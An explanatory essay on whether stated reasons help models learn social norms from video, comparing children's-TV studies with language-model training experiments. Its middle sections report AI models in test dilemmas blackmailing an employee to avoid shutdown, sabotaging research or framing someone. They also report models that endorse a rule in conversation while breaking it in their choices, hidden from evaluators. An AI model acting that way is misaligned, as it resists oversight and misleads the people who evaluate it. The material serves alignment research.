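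They should also run the whole test on two kinds of model, one trained only on video and one built on a language model. Neither would have been trained on text about the yellow trays, but the second would have already learned from other text that groups have rules and that a frown often means someone has broken one. If only the second model learned the norm from silent footage, the particular rule would have come from the video, but the general idea of a norm that made it possible to learn would have come from text. If both learned it equally well, the video-only model would have learned to interpret frowns without any text about them.

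## Adding stated reasons to what is shown

If a model trained on silent film fails the canteen test, its developers could add words to the footage, saying that people with yellow trays must go around the pillars, and perhaps why. Makers of children's television face the same choice. They can leave children to work out a story's lesson or have someone explain it, and researchers have compared the two.

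### The dog with three legs

In 2008, communication researcher Marie-Louise Mares and a colleague, Acosta, published a study of how children understood an episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On Kids' TV, Get With the Program*, kindergarteners watched for ten minutes as Clifford and his friends met a dog with three legs. The friends feared him, worried that he might make them sick, and treated him as different until he told them he just wanted to be friends.

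Adults would probably see this as a story about accepting people with disabilities, but a third of the children thought the dogs could catch the condition, according to On Wisconsin's *Social Science*. Many thought the lesson was about germs, and Bos (2021), in *Moral Comprehension of Picture Books*, adds that many only repeated plot details.

The children had some grounds for this. The likeable characters treat the dog badly for much of the episode, and one of them says this is for fear of catching "three-legged dog disease". So the soundtrack does contain moral commentary, though the most memorable example is wrong.

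Other programmes have the same structure. The researcher Drew Cingel explains in UC Davis' *Moral Lessons in Children's Television Programs May Require Extra Explanation* that in 12 minutes, children often see nine minutes of a problem or of characters excluding someone, and three minutes or less of a solution. Cingel argues in Medical Xpress (2024) that children tend to focus on whatever the characters do for most of the programme. A video model would have the same problem, because training rewards it for predicting each minute of the problem as much as each minute of the solution.

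Children may also learn the bad conduct along with the intended lesson. Douglas Gentile, a psychologist at Iowa State University, helped run a 2013 study in which children who watched more educational programmes became more relationally aggressive. Relational aggression usually means hurting others by excluding them or spreading rumours. The families who watched more may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the programmes were responsible.

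### Thirty seconds of explanation

Mares and Acosta then tested whether an explanation would help. *Learning Manners or Misbehavior* (LaMonica, 2023), a review of ten studies, describes their 2010 experiment with 128 children aged four to six. Some watched an episode of *Sagwa* or *Arthur* about including others, and some watched the same episode with a voice explaining the lesson at intervals. A control group watched a cartoon about something else.

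Without the explanations, the *Arthur* episode made children less willing to include others than children in the control group were. The episode was meant to encourage boys and girls to play together, but some children apparently learned the hostility shown at the start. Adding the explanations removed this effect. Mares and Acosta also report that the other episode made a difference only when it included the explanations, although in LaMonica's summary, children who heard them were no more inclusive than the rest.

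Cingel and colleagues used a better comparison in *Can television help to decrease stigmatization among young children?* (2020). They assigned 66 Dutch children aged four to six to a control group or to one of two kinds of insert. According to The California Aggie's *Explaining moral lessons in media can help children behave more prosocially* (2019), one group saw 30 seconds of general information before an episode of *Sofia the First*, and another saw 30 seconds explaining the episode's lesson about inclusion. Because the two introductions were the same length, a benefit from only the second would have to come from its content.

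Researchers then used puppets to ask questions such as whether the child would like to be friends with someone. The explicit insert strengthened children's intentions to be kind, which went with less stigmatising views, but only among the children who were worst at working out what other people think. Each condition had about 22 children, so this result comes from very few of them.

It is also unclear why the insert worked. In the paper's analysis, how well children understood the lesson didn't account for the effect, although Cingel says in the university's account that 30 seconds of explanation helped them understand it. The children may simply have followed an instruction to be nice. In Mares and Acosta's experiment, children's interpretations of the story did account for the difference. Neither experiment compared a bare rule with a rule and a reason, so they can't show which kind of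 moral commentary children need.

### Better answers without better behaviour

Saying that you would befriend someone is easier than doing it, and LaMonica found no study in which watching a full episode with a moral lesson made children behave better, with or without help. The review is a student's work and covers a small literature, in which researchers had usually tried each kind of help only once.

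In one of these studies, by Peebles, Bonus and Mares, 97 children aged three to five watched either an episode of *Sheriff Callie* about honesty or an unrelated one. Some answered questions about the honesty episode while watching it, by calling out, talking to an adult or touching the screen. The touchscreen version improved children's understanding of which characters had lied, but no version helped them apply the lesson to a new situation.

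In another study, 107 children of the same ages watched *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, with songs the researchers had added to put the children in a loving or playful mood. Few understood the lesson, and neither the episode nor the songs affected how much they helped or shared. But when a further 64 children watched only short music videos, those who saw one about helping were more likely to help a researcher pick up dropped pens. A song about love had no such effect. The helping song was a fairly direct instruction to do what the researchers then tested, without a long story about bad behaviour around it.

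Watching with someone else can make matters worse. Cingel, Sumter and van de Leur tested this in *The role of social context during television viewing on children's moral judgments* (2019). According to LaMonica, the study involved 80 Dutch children, some of whom watched the *Clifford* episode about inclusion alone and others with a classmate. The episode made no difference to those who watched alone, but six-year-olds who watched with a classmate became less inclusive than children who hadn't seen it. The researchers suggest that the classmate seemed like a bystander whose silence meant approval of the bad behaviour. There were few six-year-olds in that group, so the result could be chance. Still, a video model could similarly learn that queue-jumping is acceptable from all the footage in which nobody challenges it.

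Explanations may work better when they come from parents than from a recorded voice. WFSU's *How Daniel Tiger Teaches Empathy* describes a study in which the programme significantly raised children's empathy scores only when parents discussed it with them. In a survey of 636 parents, more than 70% remembered their child behaving better after seeing something, and the change lasted longer in families that talked about it afterwards. Parents' memories are unreliable. Parents also praise and remind their children, so these results don't isolate the effect of an explanation.

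An explanation may also be unnecessary when the story is clear. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* reports that hearing a story with a good example made five- and six-year-olds more honest, and that adding a direct appeal to be honest had no further effect. But these were spoken stories, which already contain a good deal of commentary.

The most useful finding for someone training a model on video is that a short explanation can stop viewers from learning the opposite of the intended lesson when most of a recording shows conduct its makers want to condemn. The evidence that explanations change children's behavior is much weaker, but each child saw only one episode, and a developer can repeat an explanation thousands of times.

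### Right conduct with and without reasons

Conduct and reasons are much easier to vary separately in a language model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the agent can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

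Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained it further on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation much like those in the tests and didn't give in. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then produced new examples by adding an instruction for the assistant, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. The assistant again never gave in, but it now said more about its ethical reasons. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

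| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| Right conduct | 15% |
| Right conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The stated reasons may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 3%, because the two sets of examples differed in other ways. The assistant wrote new responses for the second set, under an instruction that also told it to be open, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans. It may also have acted differently, for example by reporting a problem instead of quietly getting on with its work. The first set also contained some reasoning, since one of its responses describes a suggestion of sabotage as an ethical dilemma.

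The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set. To isolate the effect of the stated reasons, they would need to keep every action the same and add or remove only the sentences that justify it.

The advice in the table's last two rows came from a different kind of conversation, in which a user could get something they reasonably wanted by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant advised the user and faced no temptation of its own. Yet three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

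The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in writing it, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. A model can evidently train on a lot of advice without learning much from it, so adding millions of hurried captions to video might not teach it much either.

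Kutasov and colleagues had a model write about 12,000 stories in which AIs behave well and a narrator explains what the character thinks and why it acts. Adding these stories to other documents also reduced misconduct, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A film's narrator could similarly explain a character's reasons, which a camera can't record. But Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked, so the narrated reasons may not be why these stories helped.

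### Why someone might prefer cream cheese

The Claude experiments changed the examples of conduct along with the reasons, but *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the examples the same. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining is further training on documents, after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of behaviour. Li and colleagues trained their models on many artificial documents discussing a spec before training them on any examples of the behaviour it described.

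In their simplest experiment, the examples were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like cheap, widely available things, because they like American things, or because of the taste. As with the trays that people returned to save work or to keep birds away, more examples of the same kind wouldn't settle which reason was right.

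Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set of documents attributed them to valuing affordability, and the other to a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When asked about other subjects, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

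The documents and conversations together had a larger effect than the documents alone. So the documents affected what the models learned from the example conversations, and those conversations strengthened the documents' effect.

The same method reduced misconduct in a version of the blackmail tests. Here the spec explained, among other things, why an AI shouldn't do harm to avoid being replaced. After training on text about the spec and then on ordinary conversations that followed it, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 5% of tests instead of 68%, and Qwen3-32B in 7% instead of 54%. When trained only on conversations that included written reasoning, the models misbehaved in 48% and 14% of tests, respectively.

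The advantage of reading documents first didn't always last. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With Qwen3-32B, conversations that included reasoning eventually worked about as well without the documents, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may therefore reduce the number of examples needed. It is also possible that one method is still better but the test had become too easy to show the difference.

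Li and colleagues also compared three specs: one with five bare rules, one that explained the values behind each rule, and one of about the same length as the second that gave more detailed rules instead of explanations. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. The explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model twists a rule to justify harming someone. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules.

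A coffee-buying robot might show a similar difference. If developers tell it only to join the back of the queue, that instruction won't cover a counter with two queues and one till. They could add rules for that case and any others they think of, or explain that people who came first should be served first. The results suggest that either would help, but only the explanation covers cases they didn't think of.

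### When the examples contradict the reasons

The cheese preferences fitted both explanations perfectly, but real conduct is rarely that consistent. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined what happens when a few examples contradict what a model has read.

The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. They could pick the cheapest ship or follow a charter, a made-up set of rules about which ship should go. Before seeing any examples, one copy of the language model GLM-4.5-Air read 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required.

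When the two aims later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result with a larger model and more complicated rules.

Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The opposite change had a smaller effect on the profit-seeking model, reducing its profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

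This is less surprising than it looks, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both aims equally well. By Bayes' rule, they didn't change the odds that the reading had set between the charter and profit. Suppose the reading had made the charter a million times as likely as profit, and each contradictory example was ten times as likely to come from someone who wanted profit. Six such examples would make the odds even, and 164 would leave almost no doubt that the aim was profit. These ratios are invented, and a language model doesn't calculate like this, but they show how a few informative examples can outweigh a lot of reading.

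A person might have treated the 164 cases as lapses, just as one child running across a memorial doesn't show that everyone is allowed to. The model apparently didn't. It could still describe the charter, and when Baines and colleagues asked about its preferences, its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before, so an evaluator who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

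The other problem was rules that the examples never covered. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Every model learned those five, including one that had never read the charter, so the examples were enough to teach them. On the two clauses without examples, reading the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%.

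Some of the documents showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses, and even these gains depended partly on those examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced those documents with the same amount of general description, the gains shrank, so the models learned something from commentary alone, but not enough to rely on.

This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Claude's training on advice, which improved conduct without showing an assistant resisting temptation. Claude Sonnet 4 had already had extensive training in good behaviour and must have known that blackmail is wrong, so the advice may have led it to apply something it knew. Baines and colleagues' models had to learn an unfamiliar rule. A made-up norm about yellow trays is more like the charter, while an agent that already knows about queues from text may be more like Claude.

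How a model is trained also matters. Baines and colleagues trained another model, Gemma 4 26B, with rewards instead of examples to imitate. The rewarded choices again fitted both aims, but without written reasoning, the model that had read the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that hadn't. With examples to imitate, the gap was 34 points. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper ship anyway. This could be a problem for robots that learn to walk among pedestrians from rewards for reaching a destination.

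### Ways to add commentary to video

All three sets of experiments on language models used only text, so applying their results to video is an inference. A chat transcript puts both the conduct and the reasons in words, but a video model would have to connect a sentence about waiting your turn with footage of a queue. It might not make that connection, however good the reason was. The examples in the experiments also showed an assistant how to behave, while most video shows strangers whose behavior the model only has to predict. A developer can still use the results to decide what to try first.

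The cheapest option is to keep the speech already in a recording. The people present often name a breach as it happens. But some footage has no sound, and even footage with plenty of speech may contain few judgements. The speaker may also be wrong, like the dog who thought a missing leg was contagious. Recorded conversations also raise privacy problems, particularly if the speakers didn't know anyone was listening.

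Captions can supply reasons where nobody on film gives any, but writing them by hand takes a lot of work. If someone needs three minutes to watch a 15-second clip, judge it and write down why, captioning 100,000 clips would take 5,000 hours. Those clips would total about 417 hours of video. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours, so the captions would cover about 0.04% of a collection that size.

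That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a small set of careful advice worked as well for Claude as a far larger set of examples. Developers could focus on explaining the clips whose reasons are hardest to infer from the footage. For example, a pair of clips of someone leaving a line for the only well, and then leaving a similar line beside a stream, needs an explanation more than another thousand clips of orderly queues do.

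A language model could write the captions much more cheaply, as one did for Guo and colleagues' walking robot, but the captions would contain its mistakes. GPT-5 and similar models portray societies as far more alike than they are, so their captions for film from Algiers might describe what Americans would think of the people in it. The developer would then have collected Algerian footage only to add judgements from text.

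A simpler option is to label a clip as showing a violation, without saying why. Labels could be useful wherever a robot imitates what it sees, because a few unmarked breaches might teach it that breaking the rule is fine, as the 164 examples did. The developer could remove the labelled clips from the examples the robot imitates but still use them to teach it how people react. Television may already affect children in a similar way. *Moral clarity decreases as viewer age increases* cites evidence that stories do more to change what children value when they clearly reward good acts or punish bad ones.

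Automatic labels would contain many mistakes, mainly because breaches are rare. Suppose 10,000 people arrive at a queue and 150 push in, the same 1.5% as in the audit's fixed-camera clips. A program that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the people who behaved properly would flag 135 real breaches and 197 false ones, so about 59% of its "breach" labels would be wrong. People would have to check the flagged clips before anyone trained on them. Even correct labels don't help with exceptions. Labelling a clip of a man pushing in for coffee as a "breach" doesn't teach a robot whether the label also applies to a diabetic who urgently needs sugar.

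Finally, developers can leave the footage unchanged and attach a model that has already learned norms from text. Most vision-language models work this way, so this option needs no new commentary. It works best for well-known norms and probably worst for the ordinary local conduct that text describes badly. The agent may also fail to notice when a norm applies, as Gemini 3 Pro did on its errands until someone described the scene.

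A more serious danger is that the part of a robot that talks may not control how it moves. The models in the ship experiment endorsed the charter in conversation but ignored it when choosing ships. A robot could likewise explain very well why queues are fair, then cut in because the program that steers it was trained with rewards for speed. Anyone judging such a robot should give little weight to its explanations until they have seen it wait its turn in a queue.

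Stated reasons and demonstrations work better together than alone, if the results from text carry over. Stated reasons seem most useful for deciding between explanations that fit the same conduct, while demonstrations make the agent more likely to act on those reasons. A developer should therefore show every important norm at least a few times, explain the cases where its limits are unclear, and look for examples that contradict the explanation. But the more commentary the developer adds, the harder it is to tell from the agent's success what it learned from watching.

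### Whose judgement the captions carry

The caption "a man rudely pushes in" contains an opinion, but a model trained on it can't determine whether that opinion belongs to the people in the queue, the person who wrote the caption, or the company that wrote the instructions.

A caption on film of the segregated lunch counter could say that the white customers object to the students sitting down, or it could say that the students are behaving badly. The first caption correctly describes an injunctive norm among those customers, while the second endorses it. A third could call the customers' behaviour unjust. Most people today would agree, but that caption would poorly describe what the customers themselves believed.

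Captions should therefore identify who disapproves. "The woman behind him objects, and two others look annoyed" gives a model evidence about the group without implying that the group is right. If developers also want the agent to adopt a norm, they can say so separately and give reasons that others can read and dispute. For everyday norms such as how close to stand, they could ask several people from the place in the film and record their disagreements as well as the majority view.

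Kutasov and colleagues' approach puts the developer's judgement first, because Claude revised its advice to fit a document that Anthropic wrote. That is defensible for advice about blackmail, but it would be harder to defend for advice about table manners in ninety countries.

### A cheese experiment with trays

The canteen example could be used to test whether stated reasons work with video as they do with text. Two copies of a model would train on the same silent film, in which people with yellow trays walk around the pillars and any who don't get a frown. The yellow trays always hold hot soup and always belong to visitors. Before training, one copy would read that the gap between the pillars is narrow and soup might scald someone, and the other that the gap is for staff.

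The researchers would then show both copies a visitor carrying a sandwich on a yellow tray between the pillars. The copy that read about soup should expect no frown, while the copy that read about staff should expect one. For a member of staff carrying hot soup, the predictions should be reversed. If both copies made the same predictions, the reading would not have affected what they learned from the film.

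Next, the researchers could add a few clips that contradict one of the explanations, such as visitors with sandwiches whom nobody minds, and raise their share of the film from 0.1% to 5%. A good learner should give up the explanation about staff once it has seen enough of these clips, because they show that explanation is false. But if the added clips show people frowning at a visitor with soup while a few others ignore him, the learner should keep both explanations and conclude only that some people don't object. The ship experiment didn't test this distinction, which a learner would constantly need to make when watching film of real queues.
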